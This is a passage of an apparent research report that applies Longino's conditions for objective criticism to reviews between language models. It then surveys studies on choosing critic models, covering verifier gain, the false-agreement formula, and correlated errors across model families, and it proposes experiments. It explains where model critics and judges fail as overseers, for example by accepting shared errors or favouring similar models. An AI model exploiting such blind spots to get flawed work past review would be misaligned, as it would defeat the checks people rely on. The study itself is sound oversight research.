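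The 1996 essay states explicitly that the condition creates duties to include people but does not give everyone equal authority on every question regardless of their record or training. *The Fate of Knowledge* calls the condition "tempered equality of intellectual authority", and Lee and Schunn explain that authority should vary with intellectual capacity, education and other opportunities. The change was mostly in name, since even the 1990 version applied only to qualified people.

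The tempered version still needs someone to decide who is qualified. If established members decide, they can silence a critic by declaring them incompetent, which is the kind of exclusion the condition is supposed to prevent.

### Assumptions that everyone shares

A community can meet all four conditions and still overlook an assumption that all its members hold. Longino warned in 2004 that good procedures may even strengthen such an assumption, because it keeps surviving them. Her remedy is to seek criticism from other communities. A claim has narrow justification if it survives criticism from every perspective within the community, and broad justification if it also survives criticism from outside. Outsiders who could spot the assumption may be too far away to consult or may not exist yet, so the community can accept its assumptions only provisionally.

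Longino's example is research on human behaviour. Behaviour geneticists look for correlations in behaviour between generations and for links between genes and behaviour. Other researchers look for causes in families and the wider social environment. Each group can find regularities that the other cannot. For instance, a study that holds the environment constant to isolate the effect of genes cannot measure the environment's effect. She argues that the two groups divide up the possible causes so differently that it makes no sense to ask which approach fits the data better. Each group accuses the other of being political, but she thinks we can understand behaviour better with both approaches.

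Kitcher (2002), in *The Third Way*, finds Longino's account fruitful but considers her pluralism, the idea that one process can have several correct accounts, unclear and poorly motivated. The case for outside critics does not depend on pluralism. Longino replies that even if only one account is correct, nobody has good reason to think they have found it until they have tested it against the alternatives. She also accepts that some questions need a definite answer, such as how fast the materials in a nuclear waste store will degrade.

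Most tasks people give language models are closer to the nuclear waste question than to the study of human behaviour. If two critics disagree about whether a program works, at least one is wrong. But the warning about shared assumptions applies directly to models, which have often learned from much of the same text and may make many of the same errors.

### Whether shared standards shut out dissent

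*How to think about shared norms and pluralism without circularity* (Eigi, 2019) describes a circle that the philosopher Anna Leuschner finds in Longino's conditions. A community must include all relevant perspectives to be objective. It needs objective standards to decide which perspectives are relevant, but only an objective community can arrive at such standards. In practice, members may use the standards they already have to keep out anyone who would challenge them. Leuschner proposes settling membership by political decision, case by case, with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as her model.

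Eigi replies that people can share standards without sharing beliefs or methods. They only have to be accountable to one another, which means treating the others' claims as relevant and answering their questions. Her example is a 2005 assessment of the Arctic climate. Indigenous people contributed knowledge of snow, ice and seasonal weather, and they reviewed and wrote parts of the report. They were not trained as scientists, but they and the scientists accepted that they had to respond to each other.

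This reply explains how a community can admit outsiders before they have learned its methods, but it is less helpful for deciding which objections to take seriously. Answering every objection at length would leave little time for anything else, so a community still needs ordinary standards for choosing among them.

Lari (2024), in *What counts as relevant criticism?*, identifies a related problem. Longino holds that a community's goals should be open to criticism, but also that a community has to answer only criticism that bears on its goals. These two claims seem to conflict when critics reject the goals themselves.

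Lari's example is a group of feminist economists who want economics to study everything people do to meet their needs, including unpaid work such as raising children. Most economists define their field by its methods, such as modelling how people choose between limited options. These economists could dismiss the criticism as irrelevant to their goals, and they have mostly ignored it. When Lari searched for references to a prominently published 1995 paper that made such a case, he found hardly any in mainstream journals.

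He resolves the problem by separating two levels of discussion. At the first level, people take a goal as given and ask whether a method or assumption serves it, so a critic who wants a different goal is off topic. At the second, people discuss the goals themselves, and a critic can appeal to the broader purposes of science. A community has to answer criticism at both levels, but by different standards.

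The distinction is useful for reviewing a model's work. A critic might object that a program sorts a list incorrectly, or that the user did not need a sorted list. The author can deal with the first objection by fixing the program. The second concerns the goal and should normally go to the user, because the author might otherwise dismiss it as irrelevant or change the task without saying so.

### When reviewers apply the same standards differently

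Lee and Schunn accept Longino's conditions but argue that shared standards are not enough, because people can apply them in biased ways without noticing. In a well-known study they describe, researchers resubmitted articles to the prestigious psychology journals that had already published them, but under invented names and low-prestige affiliations. The journals rejected nearly 90% of them, and reviewers cited "serious methodological flaws".

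That figure is weaker evidence of prejudice than it seems. The journals normally rejected 80% of submissions, so they would have rejected most of these articles the second time even if they had decided at random. Some of the result may therefore be due to inconsistent reviewing rather than prejudice about institutions. Lee and Schunn also cite evidence that reviewers tend to agree on the criteria for good work but often disagree on whether a particular manuscript meets them.

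Another study they cite is a cleaner test of bias. Participants chose between a man and a woman to manage a construction company. When the man had more education and less experience, they tended to choose him and cite his education. When the researchers swapped the qualifications, only a minority chose the woman, who now had more education. Each reason sounded acceptable by itself, so the bias was visible only when the two versions were compared.

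Lee and Schunn also analysed 423 reviews of papers submitted to a 2007 cognitive science conference. Inflammatory comments appeared in 13% of reviews of philosophy papers and 7% of reviews of psychology papers. The conference rejected about 41% of the philosophy papers and 20% of the psychology papers. Lee and Schunn suggest that a harsher reviewing culture in philosophy may be partly responsible. The philosophy papers may also have been weaker, and the two explanations cannot be separated using these figures alone.

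They propose that a community include people who differ in whom they find credible and in how heavily they weigh faults against merits. Hiding the author's name also helps with the first problem in journals, and experiments by Chae and colleagues suggest that it helps in reviews by models too. Harshness is harder to remove, and in models it can come from the prompt, as it did when Yang and colleagues pushed Llama3-8B to find errors.

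### Truth and politics

Wray also defends Longino against Kitcher's earlier charge that her account collapses into relativism because it reduces truth to what people accept. Wray answers that Longino does not define truth this way. She uses a social test, instead of truth, to separate knowledge from mere opinion. A representation of the world counts as knowledge if it has survived criticism from varied perspectives and people can use it successfully in practical projects. One reason for not requiring truth is that much scientific knowledge takes the form of diagrams, equations and physical models, which are not simply true or false.

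This test is too weak for an answer that has to be right, whatever its merits as a definition of knowledge. An answer can survive a well-run review and still be wrong. The conditions describe a good way to find errors, but a review that meets them still needs testing.

Sample raises a different concern, that the conditions express a political ideal from the liberal tradition of John Stuart Mill, who thought that society harms itself by silencing even a single dissenter. Longino mostly defends them as ways to improve knowledge, but Sample thinks that anyone who decides whom a community must listen to is also making a political choice and should defend it as one. The philosopher Kristen Intemann objects more specifically that if every perspective is useful for criticism, racist and sexist values seem to have the same claim to a place in science as feminist ones.

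Sample is right that the conditions can be justified in two ways. People may have a right to be heard, or listening to them may help a community find its mistakes. Wray cites some evidence for the second justification, from historical research suggesting that decentralised university systems respond better to criticism and new ideas than centralised ones.

When models review each other, the political justification for including a critic mostly no longer applies, unless models have a right to a hearing. The remaining reason to include a critic is that it improves the answers, which researchers can test directly. Nobody then has to keep a critic whose objections do more harm than good, so Intemann's complaint does not apply here.

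### Whether the conditions can apply to models

Longino wrote about people who hold beliefs and belong to communities. A language model may hold no beliefs, and unless its developers give it memory, it keeps nothing from a review after the conversation ends. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reasoning as a social process that takes place in socially approved settings and responds to incentives. By this definition, two models exchanging messages may not be reasoning, because it is unclear what incentives either would respond to.

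Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, point out that even human scientists cannot reliably report how they reached a conclusion. Scientists give reasons so that others can assess a claim, find where they disagree and build on the work. A model's reasons could serve the same purpose even if they do not describe what happened inside the model.

This is convincing when others can check the reason. If a critic writes that the third line of a proof divides by zero, anyone can check that line, so it does not matter whether the critic believes the claim. It is less convincing when the reason depends on the critic's own judgement, as when a model reports that an argument seems weak, because the reader then has to know how reliable the critic's impressions are.

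Much of Longino's account also concerns how people organise criticism, and this carries over to models more easily. In her account, individuals still observe and come up with ideas, and the social part is the processes that connect them. Wray stresses that Longino does not treat the community as a single mind. A developer can create a venue for criticism and write down shared standards whether or not the participants have beliefs.

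Uptake is harder to carry over to AI models. When a model revises an answer after criticism, its parameters normally do not change, so it may make the same mistake for the next user. For the correction to last, somebody has to record it where it will improve later answers, such as in the standing instructions, a test suite or the training data. A scientific community retains some corrections without anyone planning it, because its members remember the argument.

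Models are also only partly accountable. A model can reply to a critic's question, which is part of what Eigi means by being accountable. But if the system keeps ignoring sound criticism, the people who run it have to answer for that. It therefore makes more sense to apply the conditions to the models, tools and people together than to ask whether the models alone form a community.

### AI tools as objects of criticism

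Carole Lee (2026), who also co-wrote the 2011 paper on bias, applies Longino's conditions to AI differently in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*. In her account, human scientists should criticise the AI tools that judge scientific work, for example by predicting whether other researchers will be able to replicate a study.

Her main worry is a mistake called inference by false ascent. People design a measure for one purpose, describe it in more general terms, and then use it for other purposes that the general description seems to cover. Journal impact factors, for example, began as a way to help librarians decide which journals to buy. People came to see them as a measure of "scientific impact" and then used them to judge individual articles and authors.

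Lee's main example is a set of machine-learning models that Yang, Youyou and Uzzi published in 2020 to predict replication. They trained the models on 96 psychology studies and tested them on 317 others, where accuracy ranged from 65% to 78%. A study counted as replicated if the team repeating it judged that it had been. But the project that supplied the training data had reported several ways to define success:

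| Definition of a successful replication | Share of studies that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The new result is statistically significant in the same direction | 36% |
| The replication team judges that the study replicated | 39% |
| The original effect lies within the new study's 95% confidence interval | 47% |
| The old and new data combined show a significant effect in the original direction | 68% |

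The epidemiologists Lee cites say the last definition is better for deciding how much confidence to have in a scientific claim. Yang, Youyou and Uzzi used the second, partly because every replication study reported it, which gave them more data. They then presented their models as a way to improve confidence in findings. Based on the percentages in the table, even a model that predicted the teams' judgements perfectly would disagree with the combined-data definition on at least 29% of the studies, assuming both percentages cover the same studies.

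High accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a tool suits a particular job. Lee argues that scientists should keep debating what each tool is for and how reliable it is for that purpose, and she uses Longino's conditions to describe how that debate should work. She notes that this is difficult with commercial models, because outside scientists can change the prompts but not the model itself.

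Developers can easily make the same mistake with a critic model. They might test it on arithmetic errors, describe it as good at finding errors, and then have it review legal arguments. Phalod's tests showed that even within question answering, a model can judge one kind of question much better than another. A critic's authority should therefore depend on its record with the kind of question under review. This is also a reasonable way to interpret "tempered" equality.

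### Diverse teams of models

Singer and Garzino Demo include models as participants in the group. They argue that AI developers focus too much on building a single very capable model, when scientific progress usually comes from groups whose members think differently from one another.

They expect three benefits from such groups. First, different members explore more possible solutions. Second, unpopular ideas survive longer, as happened with peptic ulcers. For decades, most researchers blamed stomach acid, and one influential study seemed to rule out bacteria, but a few people kept working on the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be correct. Third, some members can stay close to the evidence while others take risks, and it is hard for one researcher to do both at once.

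Singer and Garzino Demo do not think that a model can get these benefits by criticising itself. If its training data lacked information about a chemical interaction, its criticism will generally have the same gap. They also dismiss "mixture of experts" models, which send different pieces of text to different parts of one network. Developers train those parts together towards a single objective, so they tend to share blind spots.

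They describe three ways to make a team of models more diverse:

- Sample more randomly, so that copies of one model give different answers.
- Give copies of one model different roles, such as an economist and a political theorist.
- Use models with different training data or different designs.

Their argument for the second method is hard to reconcile with their criticism of self-review. They write that different roles can provide the benefits of diversity without a second underlying model. But they consider a copy playing devil's advocate inadequate, and a copy playing an economist has the same gaps in its training. Roles may help a model use knowledge it already has, but cannot fill those gaps. The third method has the best chance of supplying the missing knowledge.

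The paper contains no experiments on teams of models. It relies on research on human groups and on a mathematical result by Hong and Page that diverse problem solvers can be expected to outperform experts on sufficiently hard problems. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that nothing in these mechanisms is specific to humans. That may be true, but whether existing models differ in the right ways still has to be tested. Huang and colleagues found that voting worked better than debate, but their debates used copies of a single model, so their result doesn't settle this question.

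Singer and Garzino Demo also expect disagreement to be less of a burden for models than for people, since it causes no personal friction and many models can work in parallel. They don't account for the harm that mistaken objections do. A wider range of critics will probably find more real errors, but it may also produce more false alarms. Diversity is therefore useful only if the group can distinguish real errors from false alarms, and Singer and Garzino Demo write much more about how to create disagreement than about how to resolve it.

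### Questions for a review between models

The questions below are this report's own adaptation of Longino's conditions to criticism between models. They do not come from Longino, Lee, or Singer and Garzino Demo.

| Longino's condition | Question about the review process |
|---|---|
| Recognised venues | Is there a fixed point at which a critic can challenge the answer's evidence, method, assumptions and reasoning, and does the criticism reach whoever decides? |
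| Uptake of criticism | Does sound criticism change the answer, does the author give a checkable reason when it rejects a criticism, and does anyone save the correction for later use? |
| Shared standards | Do the author and critic work from the same written requirements, and can either of them report a problem with the requirements to the user? |
| Tempered equality | Does every qualified critic get a hearing, and does its influence depend on its record with this kind of question instead of its confidence, its developer's reputation or the number of copies that agree? |

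## Choosing a critic model whose errors differ

If no program can check an answer, a second model can review it, which helps when the reviewer is right about something that the model that wrote it, the author, got wrong. When both make the same mistake, the critic approves a wrong answer, and when only the critic is mistaken, it objects to a right one. A useful critic therefore has to be good at the task and make its errors in different places from the author. Longino similarly wanted critics who are qualified but hold different assumptions.

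### Verifier gain

The simplest critic reads a finished answer and either accepts or rejects it. Let a be the author's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the critic accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Right answers that pass make up a·t of the total, and wrong answers that pass make up (1 − a)·f. The precision of the critic's acceptances is the share of accepted answers that are right:

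precision = a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f)

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, subtract the author's accuracy from this figure and call the difference verifier gain.

Suppose an author gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. A critic accepts 90% of the right answers, which is 540, and 30% of the wrong ones, which is 120. Of the 660 accepted answers, 82% are right, a gain of 22 points over the author's 60%. If the critic accepts 60% of the wrong answers instead, 780 answers pass, only 69% are right, and the gain drops to 9 points. A critic that accepts everything has a gain of zero, although it never rejects a right answer. With a shortened prompt, one critic that Tanveer tried came close to this, leaving all 100 final answers unchanged.

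The critic affects precision only through the ratio of t to f. A critic that accepts 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has the same precision as one that accepts 90% and 30%. But for the author above, the first critic rejects 78% of all answers and the second rejects 34%. Verifier gain doesn't account for the effect of those rejections.

Lu and colleagues use the gain to predict how much a pair improves when the author keeps answering a question until the critic accepts. They tested this on 144 pairings of author and critic, with up to ten attempts per question. Pairs with a higher gain improved more, and the relationship was stronger with ten attempts than with three.

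The gain is better for ranking critics than for forecasting a score, though, because it can be much too high when some questions are harder than others. Suppose the author always gets half of the questions right and the other half right 20% of the time. Its overall accuracy is still 60%, and the first critic's precision is still 82%. But if the author retries until the critic accepts an answer, accuracy reaches only 71%. Precision counts only the answers accepted on the first pass, when the critic rejects many answers to the hard questions. With repeated attempts, every hard question eventually gets an accepted answer, and more than half of those answers are wrong.

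### Checking solutions from the same family and from others

Lu and colleagues compared models judging their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models in other families. The main comparison uses 21 finished models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The paper also includes base models, which lack the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason at length. The abstract and the appendix both give a total of 37 models, but the set-up describes only 33, of which 12 are base models. The other four are Llama base models, which the paper tests on writing solutions but does not report on as critics.

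The nine task sets cover satisfiability, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, school maths, competition maths, everyday knowledge, graduate-level science, and two groups of exam subjects. Each critic received a question and a model's answer, reasoned in writing, and judged the answer correct or incorrect.

On average, models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from checking those of models in the same family, and most from checking those of models in other families. More accurate models were not better at improving their own answers. Compared with less accurate models, they accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but a slightly smaller share from other families.

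The contrast was sharpest for the two families of reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, which gained almost nothing from self-checks. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models have already done most of the checking they can do before they answer. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of solutions from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. A comparison of Qwen base models with their post-trained versions also fits this explanation. Post-training made the models better at solving problems and at checking other families' solutions, but it reduced what they gained from checking their own.

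Critics helped most with maths, Sudoku and satisfiability, where checking an answer is often easier than finding one. They helped less with exam questions and everyday knowledge, because checking those answers takes much the same knowledge as writing them. Checking is no easier for matrix multiplication either, since the obvious way to check a product is to compute it again.

### How much of the gain comes from family

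These results may overstate the case for a critic from another family, because the three kinds of checking also differ in how good the authors are. A strong model that checks itself always has a strong author to check, while many of the authors it checks from other families are small and weak, which leaves more room to improve. The critic that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones gains 22 points with an author that is 60% accurate, but only 6 with one that is 90% accurate.

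That arithmetic does not explain why strong models accept more of their own wrong answers, but question difficulty might. A strong model's remaining errors are mostly on hard questions, where any critic would struggle. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that tried 15 models as both answerer and critic and found that a stronger answerer's errors are much harder to detect.

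Lu and colleagues also measured the similarity of two models' solutions, using a program that converts text into numbers representing its meaning. Critics accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. In pairs from different families, the gain fell as similarity rose. These results fit Lu and colleagues' explanation that models are more likely to accept reasoning like their own. The results may also reflect ability, if models of similar strength write similar solutions and fail on the same hard questions.

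Some of the model families are closely related. All four models in the DeepSeek family are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on its own reasoning model's output, and Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 count as separate families although they come from the same developer. Some of the "cross-family" benefit therefore comes from pairs with a common origin. This suggests that later training can change how a model judges solutions. It also makes the results a poor guide to whether it is worth buying from a second developer.

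### The false-agreement formula

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate a critic's accuracy from its overlap with the author model. They have two models judge the same list of claims, which neither model wrote. False agreement is the share of false claims that both models accept. These claims are the dangerous ones because neither model objects, so nobody has a reason to check them again.

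Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model wrongly accepts. If the errors were independent, both models would accept a share p₁p₂. To allow for overlap, score each model 1 on a false claim it accepts and 0 on one it rejects. The covariance of the two scores is, by definition, the rate at which both are 1 minus p₁p₂. The correlation ρ is that covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives

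false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The formula is exact and assumes nothing about why the models err. Here is what it gives for an author that accepts 20% of false claims:

| Critic's error rate | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.26 | ρ = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 8.2% | 9.8% |
| 30% | 6.0% | 10.8% | 12.6% |

If a critic is as accurate as the author and its errors have a correlation of 0.36 with the author's, false agreement is 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces false agreement to 8.2%, while halving the critic's error rate reduces it to 6.3% even if the correlation stays at 0.36. A less correlated critic can increase false agreement if it is also less accurate. With a correlation of 0.26 and an error rate of 30%, false agreement rises to 10.8%, and the correlation would have to fall below about 0.21 for this critic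 to improve on the original.

Dividing false agreement by the author's error rate gives the share of the author's errors that the critic would also accept, which serves as f in the precision formula. This share is 49%, 41% and 32% for the three critics with false agreement of 9.8%, 8.2% and 6.3%, respectively.

### What changing family did to shared errors

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, with between 1.7 and 405 billion parameters, on claims from five datasets, including short factual statements, popular misconceptions, questions about a passage, and film reviews. They took each model's verdict both from the probability it gave to answering "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true and from a probe, a simple classifier they trained to tell true claims from false ones using the model's activations. To compare families, they used mass-mean probes, which use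 the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and logistic probes, which directly fit a boundary between true and false claims.

| | Pairs from one family | Pairs from two families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

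Pairing models from different families reliably lowered the correlation but hardly changed how many false claims both models accepted. With logistic probes, false agreement rose slightly.

One reason is that two of the five families had only one model each. Those models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, mixed pairs had an advantage of about one point with mass-mean probes and none with logistic ones. The one-point advantage was no longer clear among models of similar size. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair matters far more than the choice of family.

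Picking the pair with the lowest correlation worked badly. On the short factual statements, the two least correlated models accepted the same false claim 4.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. On the questions about passages, the figures were 12.8% and 6.3%. The least correlated pairs consisted of weaker models, and their extra errors outweighed the benefit of lower correlation.

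Accuracy also explains why the probes had less false agreement than the models' own yes-or-no verdicts. When Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the verdicts so that both methods accepted the same number of claims, false agreement was 13.3% for the verdicts and 9.1% for the mass-mean probes. Nearly all of the difference was in p₁p₂, the part of false agreement that depends only on accuracy. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the verdicts' errors.

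The family comparison is limited as a guide to choosing a critic because it used probes that researchers trained on labelled claims, while most people who use a commercial model see only its text. The team also turned off the reasoning modes of the six models that had them, so no model could reason before judging. A critic that works through a claim in writing may share more or fewer errors with the author.

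### A lower bound that needs no answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a lower bound for it without that knowledge by pairing each claim with a complement so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, one claim might state that 61 is less than 72, and its complement that 61 is the greater number. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. The consistency floor is the share of pairs in which both models accept both claims. Each of these pairs contains one false claim that both models accepted, so false agreement can't be lower than the floor.

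Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. The lower bound on false agreement is then 6%, while the actual rate is 10%. In the other four pairs, at least one model rejects the true claim and so doesn't contradict itself. If both reject it, their verdicts look exactly like two correct ones. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no higher lower bound is possible without labels or further assumptions.

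The share of false agreement that the floor captures depends on how the models fail. For the models' own verdicts, it was 71% to 98%, depending on the dataset. Much of that came from models that answered "Yes" to almost everything and therefore often contradicted themselves. Adjusting for this bias lowered the range to 30% to 78%. For mass-mean probes trained on both claims of each pair, the share was as low as 5%, because that training had made them consistent but not always correct.

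A high floor is therefore good evidence against a pair of models, but a low floor doesn't show that the pair is safe. On three of the datasets, when a typical pair's adjusted verdicts both accepted something, it was false 8% to 37% of the time, but the floor was only 2% to 11%.

The statements must be real complements, so that exactly one is true. "The lease allows subletting" and "The lease allows subletting with the landlord's consent" can both be true, so two models that accept both may have made no mistake. A complement may be hard to write for a long argument or a piece of advice, so the method is best suited to separate factual claims, such as dates, quantities, or whether a document contains a particular clause.

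### Better models make more similar errors

A more accurate critic model may also make errors more like those of the model it critiques. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, HELM (71 models) and Hugging Face's (349 models). When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on HELM and 42% of the time on Hugging Face's leaderboard. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time, respectively.

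Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models agree on their errors. On HELM, agreement rose by about 2 points if the models came from the same company and by about 13.5 if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, less than a shared company (nearly 7) or a shared architecture (nearly 8). More accurate models made more similar errors on both leaderboards, but the importance of model family depended on which models were compared.

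A different company name does not guarantee a different model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reach a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match 82% of the time by chance. Plain agreement would make them look similar when they are not. The standard correction, called error consistency, is

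(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This measure equals 0 for independent models and 1 for models that are right and wrong on exactly the same questions. Goel and colleagues refined it to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the probability each model gives to every option. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

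Some of this convergence may come from the tests. When the answer key is wrong, the best models will all be marked wrong for giving the right answer. The questions that good models still get wrong may also be ones with one especially tempting wrong option. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly with difficulty, which counts against difficulty as the main cause but doesn't rule out faulty keys.

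Sharing errors with the model it is judging also distorts a critic's judgement. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. They simulated each judge by using its own answers as the key, so it underrated stronger models because it could not give credit for right answers to questions it got wrong itself.

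### Newer measurements

More recent models show the same pattern, with a small advantage to choosing a critic from a different family. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured error correlations among 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of standard tests, the average correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them. On a harder set of exam questions, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. For two models that are each wrong 10% of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.53 to 0.46 would reduce the share of questions both get wrong from 5.8% to 5.1%.

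Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 models approve or reject fixed items such as maths solutions and short programs. After adjusting for ability and type of task, they found no clear effect of model family on how often models wrongly approved the same bad items. Open models from different families had an average latent correlation of about 0.6, meaning the correlation between the hidden scores assumed to lie behind each yes or no. For two models with error rates of 20%, that corresponds to about 0.37 on the ordinary scale, which is close to the figures from Gorbett and colleagues. When one model judged the same items several times, the median latent correlation was 1.00, so asking the same model again with the same prompt adds very little.

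*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) also finds shared failures between models with no common lineage and links these failures to judges approving too many answers.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, which it compares with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This is weaker evidence of shared flaws than it seems. A forecasting error is the gap between a probability and what happened, and part of that gap comes from events nobody could have predicted. Even two perfect forecasters would have errors with a correlation of 1, because they would give the same probabilities. The human range also comes from an earlier study, so the difference between humans and models may partly reflect different questions.

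### Why the two main studies seem to disagree

Lu and colleagues recommend critics that "think differently" from the model whose work they review, while Gorbett and colleagues call the benefit of using a critic from a different model family "largely illusory". Their experiments differ in nearly every way that could affect the results.

| | Lu and colleagues | Gorbett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
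| What the critic judges | Another model's solution | A fixed claim that neither model wrote |
| How it reaches a verdict | By reasoning in writing | Through a probe, with no written reasoning |
| What counts as success | Higher precision than the author's accuracy | Fewer false claims that both models accept |
| Differences in accuracy | Mixed in with differences in family | Separated by the formula and by matched comparisons |
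| Families | Four, two of them from one developer and a third built on its models | Five, with separate origins |

On one point they agree. Models that are less alike share fewer errors, and they differ mainly on how much that is worth.

The first row of the table probably matters most. A critic can share an author's error because it would have made the same error alone, or because the author's solution misled it. Only the first can happen with fixed claims. Zhang and Shrestha's prime-counting example shows a critic being misled, since it was right only when it worked alone. If a familiar style of reasoning makes a solution more persuasive, a critic from another family could have an advantage that Gorbett and colleagues could not have detected. They acknowledge that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's writing.

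The other likely explanation is that much of the advantage in Lu and colleagues' results comes from accuracy. Pavlíček and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they changed the critic's family but kept its size class the same. In their fact-checking system, two models propose quotations for and against a claim, and a third, the auditor, decides what each quotation establishes. A program then derives a verdict from the quotations that pass, or gives none. Using an auditor from another family did not make the verdicts correct more often (77% to 81% were correct, depending on the set-up) or more independent of those a single model gave after reading the same evidence. But the auditor did not see how the other models had interpreted the quotations, so their reasoning could not persuade it. The result supports Gorbett and colleagues, but Lu and colleagues may still be right about full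 solutions.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested critics on 30 complete programs, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in new conversations found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer for this work. Using a different developer's model was not enough to improve on self-review, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third developer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The study's records of its Claude reviews are also weak, and Song excluded one run because its findings might not have been the model's unedited output.

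A decisive experiment would start with one author's solutions to a large set of questions, including several hundred wrong ones. The critics would be a model from the author's family and one from another, chosen to be equally accurate when they answer the same questions alone. Each would judge every solution in three forms:

- the full solution as the author wrote it
- the same argument in another model's wording
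- only the final answer

If the outsider accepts fewer wrong answers only when it sees the full solution in the author's wording, the author's style must be misleading its relative. If the outsider's advantage is the same in all three forms, the two families make different mistakes of their own. If it has no advantage in any form, accuracy probably explains most of what Lu and colleagues found. Detecting a drop in false acceptances from 49% to 41% would take about 600 wrong answers per critic, or fewer if both critics judge the same ones. Repeating the experiment with several authors would show whether the result depends on one unusual pair.

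### How to pick a critic

Accuracy on the kind of question under review should come first when choosing a critic, and a model's size is a poor substitute for measuring that accuracy. In Pavlíček and colleagues' experiments, a 9-billion-parameter model judged 186 of 300 claims correctly, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family judged only 156 correctly, because the larger model declined to decide far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide.

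Better models tend to make similar errors, but that is not a strong reason to prefer a weaker critic. In the earlier example with an author that accepts 20% of false claims, reducing the critic's error rate from 20% to 10% lowered false agreement from 9.8% to 6.3%. To cancel that improvement, the correlation between their errors would have to rise from 0.36 to about 0.65, close to the highest value possible with those error rates.

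Choosing a critic is harder when the author is already the best model available, because every outside critic is less accurate. An outside critic can still catch more of the author's errors than a copy of the author can. Suppose the author is wrong 5% of the time, and a copy's errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the author's. The copy would miss about 90% of the author's errors. An outside critic that is wrong 10% of the time, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.36 with the author's, would miss about 57%. But if the outside critic also rejects 10% of right answers, then 1,000 answers will produce 95 false alarms and only about 21 caught errors. The outside critic is therefore useful only if a later step can distinguish the caught errors from the false alarms.

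Once accuracy has narrowed the field to two or three candidates, the next step is to test how much their errors overlap with the author's. Each candidate judges the same set of the author's answers, some right and some wrong, in a new conversation. The share of wrong answers it accepts reflects both its accuracy and its overlap with the author, so there is no need to calculate a correlation. When the author is accurate, the share of right answers it rejects matters just as much. With 100 wrong answers, a measured acceptance rate of 40% could be off by about 10 points either way, so small differences between candidates may be due to chance.

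Model family can then decide between candidates that are otherwise about equal. Comparing families takes no testing, and the errors of a critic from another family are usually somewhat less correlated with the author's. Family may matter more for questions of fact. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a second model's reaction to an answer as a sign of whether the answer is right. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, a different model of the same size was enough, and a much stronger one did not improve the signal. A stronger second model did help on open-ended trivia.

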